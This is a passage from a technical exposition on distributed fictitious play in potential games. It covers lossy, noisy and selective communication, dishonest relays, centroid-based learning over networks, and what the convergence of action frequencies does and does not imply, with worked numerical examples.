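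The links can even become less reliable over time. If a message gets through in round t with probability 1/√t, the outages still become short compared with t. If that probability is 1/t, the chance that every message from round t+1 through round 2t fails is exactly 1/2, so outages that double the length of the record keep happening. Swenson and colleagues point out that their robustness theorem also covers gossip protocols, in which agents exchange messages at irregular times.

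Fictitious play needs no minimum rate of communication, because the empirical frequencies of play change more slowly over time. Other algorithms can require a minimum. *A Poisson Jump-driven SDE Approach to Distributed Gradient Descent with Sparse Communication* (2025) derives a rate of random communication that is enough to keep distributed gradient descent stable. In its experiments, communicating more often than this did not improve the worst-case speed of convergence.

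The effect of lost messages depends on what each message contains. If it reports only the sender's latest action and is lost, the receiver never learns that action. With half of all messages lost over 10,000 rounds, the receiver's estimate of a frequency near 1/2 is typically off by about 0.005. If each message instead contains the sender's action frequencies so far, the next one to arrive makes up for all the lost ones. After 10,000 rounds, an estimate that is two rounds old is then off by at most 0.0002.

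### Noisy and rounded messages

A noisy channel can also change a message. Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) studied this in *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* for log-linear learning, a rule under which agents revise their actions one at a time and are more likely to choose actions with higher payoffs. Each agent has two actions and wants to match its neighbours. A link either reports the wrong action with probability p or loses the report with probability ε. If agents average over the noise, the gain they see from switching is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2p in the first case and by 1 − ε in the second, which has the same effect as making their choices more random.

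In fictitious play, an agent that counts noisy reports of another's actions, each wrong with probability p, would in the long run estimate a frequency f as p + (1 − 2p)f. This error does not change which action looks best in Akyol and Vasconcelos's game, because it shrinks every gain by the same positive factor. In other potential games, it can make the wrong action look best. Suppose two agents each get 1 for matching on A and 9 for matching on B, and agent 2 gets a bonus of 10 for playing A. Agent 2 always plays A, so agent 1 should too. But if one report in five is wrong, agent 1 estimates agent 2's frequency of A at 0.8. It then expects 0.8 from A and 1.8 from B, so it plays B forever.

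An agent who knows p can correct for this by subtracting p from its estimate and dividing by 1 − 2p. The remaining random error shrinks roughly like 1/√t as reports accumulate, which is fast enough for either convergence proof. Akyol and Vasconcelos instead let agents send each action several times, and show that play approaches the averaged case as the number of repetitions grows. Fictitious play already averages over a long record of reports, so agents don't need to send any action more than once.

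Rounding errors are harder to eliminate than noise. According to *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026), averaging rounded values can leave permanent errors. For example, if agents always round frequencies to the nearest hundredth, a report can be off by 0.005 no matter how long they play. Agents can avoid this by sending whole-number counts of their actions, which takes about 14 bits per action after 10,000 rounds and 20 after a million.

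### Agents who choose when to send

Since frequencies change ever more slowly, most late messages contain almost nothing new. In Aydın and Eksin's algorithm, agent i contacts agent j only if two tests both succeed:

- The distance between i's latest action and its own frequencies lies between two thresholds. If it is very small, i has been repeating itself and has no news. If it is very large, i is probably still undecided.
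- Agent i's frequencies differ by more than a third threshold from the last ones that j acknowledged receiving.

The acknowledgement is a single bit, and it can get lost too. If it does, agent i merely sends some messages that j doesn't need.

Aydın and Eksin simulated 20 agents and 20 targets for 10,000 rounds, with 60% of messages and 90% of acknowledgements getting through. Agents who applied both tests tried to use 44% of the links in an average round, compared with 90% for agents who checked only the upper threshold. With both tests, the agents contacted everyone at first and almost nobody by the end.

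In further runs, looser thresholds reduced the total number of messages, to 27% of the links in one case. The agents sent more messages in the first few rounds, which let them coordinate sooner and send fewer afterward. However, the agents that always tried to communicate also had different settings for memory and inertia, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of the tests.

Aydın and Eksin's convergence proof requires that if an agent repeats one action for long enough, the others have a positive probability of learning it. They need not track it accurately in every round, because agents in this model have inertia: they sometimes repeat their last action instead of best-responding. In ordinary fictitious play, a fixed communication threshold could leave a permanent error as large as the threshold. Agents could instead let the threshold shrink to zero. Messages would still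 become rare, because a frequency needs at least ηt/(1 − η) rounds after round t to change by η.

### Truthful reports

All these results assume that agents report honestly. Swenson, Eksin and colleagues state that their agents communicate as the algorithm prescribes, because the aim is to compute an equilibrium together. The assumption is reasonable if one engineer programs the whole team and nothing breaks.

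If agents have different owners, an agent can gain by lying, even in a potential game. Suppose two agents want to match, but agent 1 gets 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, while agent 2 gets 1 for A and 2 for B. This game has an exact potential Φ, which is 2 if they match, 1 if agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, and 0 if agent 1 plays B and agent 2 plays A. If both start with B and report honestly, they play B forever and agent 1 gets 1 per round. If agent 1 instead claims that it has always played A, agent 2 switches to A. Agent 1 follows one round later and gets 2 per round from then on. The lie changes which equilibrium they reach, but play still converges.

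An agent who passes on false reports about others can prevent convergence. Suppose agents 1 and 3 want to match and can communicate only through agent 2. If agent 2 always tells agent 1 that agent 3 plays A, and tells agent 3 that agent 1 plays B, the two mismatch forever, just as they would with no link. Sending time-stamped copies of each report by three routes that share no relaying agent protects against a single dishonest relay, because it can corrupt only one copy and the receiver can accept the version in the other two. This doesn't help when the sender lies about its own actions, because all three copies then contain the same lie.

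## Can agents track only the population's average play?

Yes, tracking the average is enough if the agents are interchangeable. In histogram sharing, each agent stores and sends a row of frequencies for every agent, so its messages grow with the number of agents. In empirical centroid fictitious play, an agent keeps just one row, the average of everyone's frequencies, and best-responds as if every other agent drew its actions from that average. For 100 robots choosing among 10 targets, this cuts a message from 1,000 numbers to 10. Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2012) introduced the idea in *Distributed Learning in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Games* for agents with identical payoffs, and Swenson and colleagues later extended it to potential games.

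### The rule and the symmetry it needs

The average, or centroid, after round t is

f̄(t) = [f(1,t) + f(2,t) + … + f(N,t)] / N

In round t+1, agent i plays an action k that maximises uᵢ(k, f̄(t), …, f̄(t)), with one copy of f̄(t) for each of the other N − 1 agents. (The average includes agent i's own record, even though agent i is only forecasting the others.)

The convergence theorem requires that all agents have the same set of actions and that Φ stay the same whenever two agents swap actions, so Φ depends only on how many agents take each action. The three-agent example meets both conditions, and so does any congestion game in which every driver can use every road and all drivers on a road have the same delay.

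A consensus equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every agent uses the same mixed strategy. All three equilibria of the three-agent example are consensus equilibria. At least one exists whenever Φ is symmetric. To see why, let x be a strategy that maximizes Φ(x, …, x), and suppose an agent could gain g by switching from x to some action k. By symmetry, every agent could gain g the same way. If all of them shifted a small probability h from x to k, Φ would rise by about Nhg, which contradicts the choice of x.

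By the theorem, the profile in which everyone uses f̄(t) approaches the set of consensus equilibria, whatever the agents do in the first round and however they break ties. This still holds if agents use estimates of f̄(t), as long as the errors shrink fast enough for the summation proof to work.

### Where the proof uses symmetry

The proof follows Φ at the profile (x, …, x), where x = f̄(t). Let aⱼ be agent j's new action and ā the average of all the new actions. Every copy of x moves by (ā − x)/(t+1), so the first-order change in Φ is 1/(t+1) times

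Σᵢ [Φ(ā in place i) − Φ(x, …, x)]

with x in all the other places. But no agent chose ā. Each agent j chose aⱼ, which is a best response in place j. Since Φ is linear in each place,

Φ(ā in place i) = (1/N) Σⱼ Φ(aⱼ in place i)

Most of these terms put one agent's action in another agent's place, where it might be a bad choice. Symmetry solves this, because Φ(aⱼ in place i) = Φ(aⱼ in place j). Summing over all i then gives

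Σᵢ Φ(ā in place i) = Σⱼ Φ(aⱼ in place j)

So the first-order change is the sum of what the agents gain by best-responding to x, and the rest of the summation proof applies.

Without symmetry, the population's average play can converge to a strategy that is not an equilibrium when every agent uses it. Suppose agent 1 gets 1 for playing A and 0 otherwise, and agent 2 gets 1 for playing B and 0 otherwise, whatever the other agent does. This game has a potential, but the potential's value can change when the two agents swap actions. Agent 1 always plays A and agent 2 always plays B, so the average is half A and half B. If both agents used that average as their strategy, each could gain 1/2 by switching to the action that gives it 1.

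### Estimating the average over a network

An agent that sees only its neighbours has to estimate f̄(t). Let v(i,t) be agent i's estimate. After each round, every agent adds the change in its own frequencies to its estimate and sends the result to its neighbours. It then takes a weighted average of its own result and the ones it receives:

v(i,t+1) = Σⱼ w(i,j) · [v(j,t) + f(j,t+1) − f(j,t)]

If V(t) and F(t) list all agents' estimates and true frequencies, one row per agent, this becomes

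V(t+1) = W · (V(t) + F(t+1) − F(t))

Agents need to observe only their own actions, but the weight matrix W must be doubly stochastic so that every agent's record counts equally in the average.

In their simulations, Swenson and colleagues set the weights by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. In one common version, the link between agents i and j gets weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the two agents' neighbour counts, and each agent keeps the remaining weight for its own figure. Agents therefore only have to tell their neighbours how many neighbours they have. On the line 1 – 2 – 3, each link gets 1/3, so agents 1 and 3 keep 2/3 and agent 2 keeps 1/3.

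Suppose the three agents on this line play A, B and B in every round, and all estimates and frequencies start at zero. The true average frequency of A is 1/3 after every round.

| Round | Agent 1's estimate | Agent 2's estimate | Agent 3's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.481 | 0.333 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 0.342 | 0.333 | 0.325 |

The errors of agents 1 and 3 shrink by a third in each round. In general, let λ be the largest factor by which W can multiply the length of a column of errors that add up to zero. Here λ is 2/3. For any one action, Swenson and colleagues prove that

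length of the column of errors after round t ≤ 2√N/(1−λ) × average step up to round t

In round t+1, each agent's frequency changes by at most 1/(t+1), so it differs from the average change by at most 2/(t+1). A column of N such differences has length at most 2√N/(t+1). Each later round of averaging multiplies this length by at most λ, and λ + λ² + … is less than 1/(1−λ). The average step is about ln t / t, which gives a bound of about 0.08 for the three-agent line after 1,000 rounds. As with individual frequencies, weighting recent steps properly instead of using the average step removes the logarithm and lowers the bound to about 0.007.

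The bound is only useful if λ is below 1. An early version of the paper required W to be doubly stochastic and aperiodic, with a path for information from every agent to every other, but these conditions don't guarantee this. Suppose agent 1 copies agent 2, while agents 2 and 3 each take the average of agents 1 and 3. This W meets the conditions but turns the errors (1, −2, 1) into (−2, 1, 1), which have the same length, so λ = 1. The errors still fade over more rounds, but the bound is infinite. The journal version also requires W to be symmetric, which makes λ less than 1.

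### Why a starting error never disappears

Since the columns of W add up to 1, averaging moves error between agents without changing the total. Adding up the update over all agents gives

Σᵢ v(i,t+1) − Σᵢ f(i,t+1) = Σᵢ v(i,t) − Σᵢ f(i,t)

So the sum of the errors never changes. If it is c, every agent's error tends to c/N. For example, if one of three agents starts with an estimate 0.3 too high and the others start with correct ones, all three estimates end up 0.1 too high. Starting errors fade in histogram sharing, where each agent knows its own record, but here no agent knows the correct average.

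A permanent error in agents' estimates can keep average play away from equilibrium. Suppose many drivers choose between two identical roads, and each always overestimates the share on road 1 by 0.1. They prefer road 1 when they think its share is below 1/2, so their estimates settle at 1/2 while the true share settles at 0.4, below the equilibrium share of 1/2. The robustness theorem of Swenson and colleagues does not cover this case because the error never vanishes.

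Starting all estimates and frequencies at zero, as in the run above, avoids the problem. Each agent could also start with its own first action as its estimate, because only the sum of the estimates has to be right.

Lost messages can create the same kind of error later. Suppose agent 2's first message to agent 1 fails, and agent 1 puts the missing weight on its own figure. In the run above, agent 1's first estimate is then 1 instead of 2/3, and all three estimates settle 1/9 too high. If agent 2 also ignores agent 1's message in that round, the sum is preserved and there is no lasting error. Two linked agents therefore have to agree on whether their link worked.

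### Averaging only the neighbours' records

Eksin and Ribeiro proposed a simpler rule in their 2016 preprint. Each agent observes its neighbours' actions and uses the plain average of their frequencies to estimate the population's average play. Agents do not pass on anything they have learned about others. Eksin and Ribeiro state that these estimates approach f̄(t) at rate O(log t / t) on any strongly connected network, and cite Swenson and colleagues for the proof. But that proof does not cover the simpler rule, because it is for the update in which agents relay their estimates.

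Three agents on the line 1 – 2 – 3 who always play A, B and B, respectively, are a counterexample to the lemma. Agent 1's only neighbour always plays B, so agent 1 estimates the average frequency of A at 0 forever, although it is 1/3. Agent 3 makes the same error, and agent 2 estimates 1/2. If each agent also counted its own actions, the estimates would be 1/2, 1/3 and 0, so agents 1 and 3 would still be wrong. Eksin and Ribeiro note that the lemma is supposed to hold for any game, so it should hold for fixed actions too.

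The preprint's convergence theorem for this rule fails as well. Suppose ten drivers choose between two roads, and the delay on each road in minutes equals the number of drivers on it. They communicate over a star network, in which a central driver is linked to each of the other nine, who have no other links. All ten initially estimate that the roads are equally popular, so they are indifferent in the first round. The central driver takes road 1 and the other nine take road 2. From then on, the nine see only a driver who always takes road 1, so they stay on road 2. The central driver sees nine drivers on road 2 and stays on road 1.

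This continues forever. The average frequency of road 1 is 0.1, while the only consensus equilibrium has everyone choosing each road half the time. The outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium of any kind, because each of the nine could cut their delay from 9 minutes to 2 by switching roads.

The rule is more likely to work when agents want to match one another. Once they all settle on one action, every neighbour's record approaches the population's average. In the preprint's simulations, 50 robots each chose a direction of movement and got higher payoffs for staying close to a target direction and to one another's choices. They failed to agree within 500 rounds in 18 of 50 runs on networks that linked nearby robots, and in 5 of 50 when some of the links led to random robots instead. Eksin and Ribeiro did not run the same games with exact averages, so it is unclear how many of the failures poor estimates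 caused.

These objections concern the 2016 preprint, which preceded the journal article by Eksin and Ribeiro (2018), *Distributed Fictitious Play for Multiagent Systems in Uncertain Environments*. They do not affect the preprint's theorem on histogram sharing, which uses a different update.

### What the average leaves out

Even with good estimates, convergence of the average is weak evidence about any single agent's play. Swenson and colleagues stress that their theorem does not imply that the individual frequencies converge to an equilibrium.

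The run of A, B and B on the line shows how this approach can fail. In the three-agent game, an agent prefers A if it estimates that the average frequency of A is more than 1/3. Agent 1's estimate is always slightly above 1/3, so A is its best response in every round. Agent 3's estimate is always slightly below 1/3, so it plays B. Agent 2's estimate is exactly 1/3, so it is indifferent and may play B. The agents can therefore follow the rule and play A, B and B forever.

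The average equals the mixed consensus equilibrium, but the individual frequencies of A are 1, 0 and 0, which is not an equilibrium. Agent 1 gets 0 per round and the other two get 1 each, while any of the three would get 2 by switching alone.

Each agent's estimate still approaches its part of a consensus equilibrium. If the agents stopped learning and drew their actions independently from their estimates, each would get about 4/3 on average. The problem disappears if one action is clearly the best response to the limiting average. By a corollary in Eksin and Ribeiro's preprint, agents with accurate estimates then all settle on that action, and their individual frequencies converge too.

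The other drawback is that the theorem rules out the average converging to any equilibrium in which agents must behave differently, even if that equilibrium is better for everyone. Suppose five robots each choose one of five targets, and a robot gets 1 if it is alone at its target and 0 otherwise. In the best equilibria, every robot has its own target and gets 1. In the only consensus equilibrium, each robot picks a target at random. A robot is alone with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so on average only about two of the five robots get anything. Eksin and Ribeiro use histogram sharing for target covering because the game has no pure consensus equilibrium.

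### Several classes of agents

Many teams contain a few kinds of agents, such as fast and slow robots, and only agents of the same kind are interchangeable. Swenson and colleagues extend the rule to such teams by dividing the agents into classes. Agents in the same class must have the same set of actions, and swapping the actions played by any two of them must leave Φ unchanged. Each agent tracks the average play of each class and responds as if every other agent played the average of the class that other agent belongs to.

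In any potential game, the class averages converge to the set of Nash equilibria in which the members of each class use the same strategy, provided the errors in the estimates are O(log t / t). With one class, the method is the original centroid rule. With N classes of one agent each, it is ordinary fictitious play, so every potential game allows at least one valid division.

Identical robots don't all have to be in the same class. If an engineer splits the five identical robots into five classes, equilibria in which each robot has its own target become possible again, but this takes five rows of memory instead of one. Two classes take only two rows, but the robots within each class must still share a strategy.

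The same averaging update can track each class's average play. For a class of n agents, each member feeds in its own frequencies multiplied by N/n, and everyone else feeds in zeros. The average over the whole team is then the class average. *A Computationally Efficient Implementation of Fictitious Play in a Distributed Setting* (Swenson, Kar and Xavier, 2015) uses this method with n = 1 to track individuals, which requires no symmetry but makes the messages grow with N again. Early estimates may not be valid frequencies. On the three-agent line, if agent 1 starts with A, it feeds in 3, and after the first exchange it estimates its own frequency of A at 2. Agents therefore replace such estimates with the nearest valid probabilities before using them.

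### Choosing among radio channels

Swenson and colleagues tested the centroid rule on cognitive radios. Each user's cost depends on the channel it picks and the number of users on that channel, so this is a congestion game with a symmetric Φ.

To find the cheapest channel, a user needs the probability that k of the other N − 1 users are on channel r. Under the centroid rule, each of them picks r independently with the same probability xᵣ, so the number has a binomial distribution. The expected cost of channel r is

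Σₖ cᵣ(k+1) · C(N−1, k) · xᵣᵏ · (1 − xᵣ)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ᵏ

where k runs from 0 to N − 1 and C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the other users. With 400 users and 10 channels, this takes 4,000 terms in all, whereas the others' choices can combine in 10³⁹⁹ ways.

In ordinary fictitious play, every user has its own probability of picking r. According to Swenson and colleagues, the work then grows combinatorially with k, which is true if the calculation lists every possible set of k users. A user can avoid this by adding the others one at a time and updating the distribution of their number after each. For 399 others, this takes about 80,000 short steps per channel. The binomial shortcut reduces the work by a factor of about 200 in this game, which is useful, but the calculation is feasible without it. Users can't rely on such a count in games where payoffs depend on exactly who does what.

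The first simulation had 10 channels and 400 users, with costs that were cubic functions of the number of users. Users communicated over a random network that linked those close to each other, and they had 8.78 neighbours on average. The game had several equilibria, but from the same starting actions, users who exchanged estimates tended to reach the same equilibrium as users who knew the exact average. Neither version found noticeably better equilibria than the other.

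A consensus equilibrium also makes it easy to add a user. The others can tell the newcomer the current average, and if everyone plays that average as their strategy, the enlarged team is still close to an equilibrium.

The second simulation again had 10 channels, with quadratic costs chosen so that the game had only one consensus equilibrium. Swenson and colleagues ran it with 50, 200 and 500 users, who had between 8 and 9 neighbours on average. The estimates approached the equilibrium at about the same speed in all three cases, which suggests that the number of users has little effect on the speed. However, each case had its own randomly drawn costs, and the plotted distance measures only how far one user's estimate of the average is from the equilibrium strategy. It does not measure the individual users' frequencies.

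This result is unsurprising when users know the exact average. They all make the same forecast, so they all choose the same channel unless there is a tie. The average then moves just as a single user's record would, and the number of users matters only because it affects the costs.

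## Does convergence of frequencies mean that agents play an equilibrium?

Not always. Frequencies are averages over time, so they can settle at an equilibrium while the agents keep switching actions and get a much worse payoff than the equilibrium promises. "Convergence" can mean four different things:

| What converges | Does it hold in potential games? |
|---|---|
| The frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria | Yes, always |
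| The frequencies approach a single equilibrium | Yes, if the game has finitely many equilibria |
| The strategies used in each round approach equilibrium | Not in general |
| The actions stop changing | Yes, if the frequencies approach a strict equilibrium, but not in general |

These answers are the same for distributed fictitious play if the tracking errors vanish. When the frequencies converge to a strict equilibrium, the actions settle because the equilibrium is the only best response to every profile close to it, as Swenson and Kar show for regular games. Once the frequencies and the estimates are close enough to the equilibrium, every agent plays its equilibrium action from then on.

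### When the frequencies approach a single equilibrium

Lambert and colleagues showed that if a game has finitely many equilibria, the frequencies' steps eventually become too small to move them from one equilibrium to another. In the three-agent example, any two equilibria are at least about 0.82 apart, and round t moves the frequencies by at most 2.45/(t+1). Once the frequencies stay within 0.27 of the nearest equilibrium, switching to another would take a step of at least 0.27, which is impossible from round 9 on.

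Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *Regular Potential Games*, prove that potential games of any given size have a finite and odd number of equilibria, except for a set of measure zero. Harsanyi had proved the same for games in general, but potential games have measure zero among all games, so they could all have been exceptions.

The proof shows that almost every potential game is regular, which means that each of its equilibria meets two conditions:

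- Every action that is a best response at the equilibrium has positive probability there.
- The matrix of second derivatives of Φ is invertible, where the derivatives cover only the probabilities of actions in use.

At the mixed equilibrium of the three-agent example, this matrix has zeros on the diagonal and 3 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 6, −3 and −3, so it is invertible. The diagonal is zero because Φ is linear in each agent's own strategy, so the eigenvalues add up to zero. Since none of them is zero, some are positive and some are negative, which is why mixed equilibria are saddle points of Φ.

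Exceptions are more common in engineering than "measure zero" suggests, because engineers often choose payoffs such as 0 and 1. Suppose three robots choose between two targets, and each gets 1 if it is alone at its target and 0 otherwise. If robot 1 always goes to target A and robot 2 to target B, robot 3 gets 0 wherever it goes. Every mixed strategy for robot 3 then gives an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Robot 3 could go to A until its frequency of A reaches 0.6, then to B until that frequency falls to 0.4, and so on forever. The frequencies would stay in the set of equilibria without converging to any one of them.

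*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) uses a similar rule for an agent who is always indifferent, and gives another that depends only on the current frequency. Under the second rule, the agent writes the frequency of one action as a fraction in lowest terms, then plays that action if the numerator is odd and the other action if it is even. The frequency keeps returning to both 1/2 and 2/3. If the agent instead breaks ties at random with equal odds, the frequency converges to 1/2 with probability 1.

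Moon proves that in some zero-sum games, no tie-breaking rule makes the frequencies converge to a single limit. In these games, one agent's equilibrium strategies fill a region and all use every action, and the result holds if that agent's frequencies start outside the region. In the interior of the region, the opponent's best response gives all of this agent's actions the same payoff, so their ranking doesn't change and the agent tends to repeat an action until its frequencies leave the region. None of these games has an exact potential.

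### An equilibrium that nobody plays

Frequencies can converge to a single equilibrium while the agents fail completely to coordinate. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes an example that it credits to Fudenberg and Kreps. Two agents each get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one, so their common payoff is an exact potential. The game has two strict equilibria, in which one agent plays A, the other plays B, and each gets 1. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both agents play each action half the time and get 1/2 on average.

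Each agent starts with belief weights of 1 on A and √2 on B, as if it had already seen the other agent play A once and B about 1.41 times. In each round, it plays the action with the smaller weight, since it wants to choose a different action from the other agent. It then adds 1 to the weight of the action the other agent played.

| Round | Weights on A and B | Both agents play | Payoff | Frequency of A so far |
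|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.41 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1.41 | B | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2, 2.41 | A | 0 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 3, 2.41 | B | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3, 3.41 | A | 0 | 3/5 |
| 6 | 4, 3.41 | B | 0 | 1/2 |

This continues forever. Each agent's frequency of playing A tends to 1/2, as in the mixed equilibrium, yet the agents never earn anything. The convergence theorem still holds, because the starting weights act like an estimation error of less than 1.5/t after t rounds.

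No tie-breaking rule can change this, because each agent has exactly one best response in every round. An agent would be indifferent only if the number of times it had seen A minus the number of times it had seen B equaled √2 − 1, which is impossible because that difference is always an integer.

Without starting weights, ties occur, and breaking them at random can resolve the problem. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (1997) assumes that an agent chooses each of its tied best responses with positive probability. If both agents play A in round 1, they both play B in round 2 and are then indifferent. If each then tosses a fair coin, they choose different actions with probability 1/2 and keep them from then on. Otherwise they are indifferent again two rounds later. The chance that they are still miscoordinating after ten ties is 1 in 1,024.

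### What the frequencies leave out

The frequencies of each agent's actions don't show which actions occurred together. If the agents drew their actions independently from these frequencies, they would choose different actions in half of all rounds. In the actual run, both play A or both play B in every round. An agent that had always played A would have earned 1/2 on average against the same sequence of opponent's actions.

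Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, argue that agents would notice such a striking pattern, and that matching frequencies do not amount to learning to play a mixed equilibrium. They also show how the pattern can mislead a third agent. In their version of the game, agents 1 and 2 both play their first action in two-thirds of rounds and both play their second action in the rest. Agent 3 should choose one action if the probability that the other two make corresponding choices is at least 2/3, and a different action otherwise. In fact they do so in every round. But an agent that treats their choices as independent computes 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, and chooses wrongly forever. (This three-agent game has no exact potential, because agent 3's choice depends on the other two but does not affect theirs.)

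They propose a stricter standard that requires the probabilities agents intend to use in each round to converge. Exact best responses rarely meet it at a mixed equilibrium. An agent with a single best response plays it with certainty, and an indifferent agent has no reason to mix in exactly the proportions the equilibrium requires.

### Pure equilibria from almost every start

In continuous time, best-response dynamics rarely converge to a mixed equilibrium in potential games. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) prove in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* that the dynamics converge to a pure equilibrium from almost every starting profile in every regular potential game, and almost every potential game is regular. Monderer and Shapley had conjectured that fictitious play always reaches pure equilibria in generic two-agent potential games. The 2017 theorem is a continuous-time version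 of this conjecture for any number of agents, but it holds only for almost every starting profile.

One exceptional start is when two agents who want to match have frequencies of A equal to 1 and 0. Each moves towards what the other has been playing, and both frequencies reach 1/2, the mixed equilibrium, after ln 2 (about 0.69) units of time. If they start at 1 and 0.02 instead, agent 2's frequency reaches 1/2 while agent 1's is still 0.51. Agent 1 then turns back towards A, and both end up at A. In this game, only starts whose two frequencies add up to exactly 1 lead to the mixed equilibrium.

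The proof for larger games combines two facts. First consider a mixed equilibrium x* where every agent uses all its actions, and let d be the distance from play to x*. Φ has zero slope at x*, so its value differs from Φ(x*) by at most a multiple of d². However, best responses raise Φ at a rate of at least a multiple of d. If a path converges to x*, and G is how much Φ still has to rise to reach Φ(x*), then for some c > 0

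dG/dτ ≤ −c√G

So √G falls at a rate of at least c/2 and reaches zero in finite time. Any path that converges to x* therefore reaches it in finite time.

The dynamics also can't compress a set of starting points with positive volume into one with zero volume in finite time. A regular game has finitely many mixed equilibria, which together have zero volume, so the starting points that lead to them do too. When only some agents mix at an equilibrium, or agents mix over only some of their actions, Swenson and colleagues project play onto a smaller game that contains only the mixed actions.

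### Why this does not carry over to rounds

A result that holds for almost every start may still exclude the starts that matter in practice. Without belief weights, fictitious play begins with one action per agent, so two agents with two actions each have only four possible starts. In the matching game, two of these lie on the exceptional line.

Random belief weights don't necessarily solve the problem. In the game where the agents want to differ, let an agent's gap be its weight on A minus its weight on B. If both gaps are between −1 and 0, both agents play A, which raises both gaps by 1. Both then play B, and the gaps return to their starting values. If the gaps start at independent, uniformly random values between −1 and 1, the agents have a 50% chance of miscoordinating forever. Yet this game is regular, so the continuous-time dynamics fail only on a set of measure zero.

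The risk depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose that when the agents choose different actions, the one who plays B gets 1.01 and the other still gets 1. Each agent then compares 1.01 times its weight on A with its weight on B. The agents can choose the same action as each other in every round only if their differences between these two numbers fall in the same interval of width 0.01. If the differences start at random between −1 and 1.01, the chance of this is 1 in 201. If the agent who plays B gets √2, the chance is zero. Fudenberg and Kreps likewise report that lasting correlation is exceptional in games with two agents and two actions each, but they conjecture that it can survive small payoff changes in larger games.

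On a network, future play also depends on the agents' estimates and on messages still in transit, so delays can either preserve the miscoordination or end it. Suppose the two agents start with weights 1 and √2 but communicate through a third agent, who relays their frequencies one round late. They still miscoordinate by choosing the same action in every round. The delay only lengthens the runs, so they play A twice, then B three times, then A three times, and so on. But if agent 1 observes agent 2 directly and only the information agent 2 receives is late, the agents respond at different times. They choose different actions in round 2, the same action in round 3, and different actions from round 4 on.

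Random choices can end it too. In smooth fictitious play, agents usually choose the action with the higher expected payoff but sometimes choose another, with odds that depend on the difference in payoff. A parameter λ sets how random the choices are. *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games* (Swenson and Poor, 2019) proves that in almost every potential game with two actions per agent, the frequencies converge with probability 1 to a point near a pure equilibrium if λ is small enough. This result applies to play in rounds but assumes that agents know the true frequencies.

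In the game where agents want to differ, if one agent plays A slightly more often than in the mixed equilibrium and the other slightly less often, the deviation grows at a rate of 1/(2λ) − 1, so the mixed equilibrium is unstable if λ is below 1/2. Agents still make occasional mistakes near a pure equilibrium. For λ = 0.1, each picks the worse action about once in 22,000 rounds. Inertia, under which agents sometimes repeat their last action, can also stop them from switching at the same time.

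### Making each round's strategies converge

To play a mixed equilibrium, agents can eventually draw their actions from the frequencies they have learned. Swenson, Kar and Xavier use this idea in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*. In round t+1, each agent independently best-responds with probability 1/(t+1)ʳ, where r is between 0 and 1/2. Otherwise, it draws an action from its own frequencies. These frequencies count only the rounds in which it best-responded, so the random draws don't affect what the agents learn.

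An agent gradually stops learning and starts carrying out what it has learned. With r = 1/4, for example, it best-responds in only about a tenth of rounds around round 10,000, and has done so about 1,300 times in total by then.

The theorem is that in every potential game, the strategies used in each round approach the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1. The proof matches the agents' nth best responses with one another, much like the argument for agents who act at different times. After t rounds, each agent has best-responded about t¹⁻ʳ/(1−r) times. Two agents' counts differ by at most a multiple of √t, so the relative difference is at most of order t^(r−1/2). If r < 1/2, the resulting errors vanish, and fictitious play still converges with vanishing errors.

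This limit on r is stricter than necessary. The proof also shows that the variance of each count is less than t¹⁻ʳ/(1−r), so the counts typically differ by only about t^((1−r)/2). The ratio of this difference to the counts tends to zero for every r below 1.

If the frequencies approach the half-and-half equilibrium in the game above, the agents now earn about 1/2 per round instead of 0 because they draw their actions independently, but their actions still never settle. On a network, agents must also report which of their actions were best responses, or send the frequencies themselves, because an observer cannot tell a best response from a random draw.

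### The equilibrium need not maximise Φ

Reaching a pure equilibrium rules out saddle points, but not inferior equilibria such as all-B in the three-agent example. Neither continuous time nor a random start removes this problem. If every pair of agents' frequencies of A sum to less than 2/3, B is everyone's best response and remains so as the frequencies fall. These profiles make up 2/27 (about 7%) of all possible starts, and all of them lead to all-B.

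## How does inertia make the actions themselves settle?

Two agents who want to differ but keep choosing the same action could break the pattern if only one of them switched. In the example with starting weights of 1 and √2, both play A in round 1 and then want to switch to B. If agent 2 switches but agent 1 repeats A, they choose different actions in round 2. Both now prefer to keep those actions, and they do so forever.

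Inertia makes agents hesitate at random. In each round, an agent repeats its last action with a fixed probability ρ and otherwise best-responds to its estimates. The agents draw independently, so if both want to switch, exactly one does with probability 2ρ(1−ρ), which is 1/2 for ρ = 1/2. In potential games whose pure equilibria are all strict, agents who use inertia and also discount old rounds reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 and stay there.

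Without inertia, two agents can easily get stuck in a cycle. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies agents who best-respond only to the last round's actions, in games where the potential of each action profile is random. With two agents and enough actions, play falls into a two-round cycle within 16 rounds with probability at least 99%. The cycle alternates between (a, b) and (a′, b′), where (a, b′) and (a′, b) are both equilibria, so the agents would reach an equilibrium if one of them repeated its action while the other switched. In simulations with three or more agents and many actions, though, play usually reached an equilibrium without inertia.

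### Discounting old rounds

Agents with inertia usually replace the ordinary frequencies with discounted ones:

f(i,t+1) = (1−α) · f(i,t) + α · a(i,t+1)

Here α is a constant between 0 and 1, and an action from n rounds ago has weight α(1−α)ⁿ. With α = 0.2, the last ten rounds make up 89% of the frequency. With α = 1, only the last round counts.

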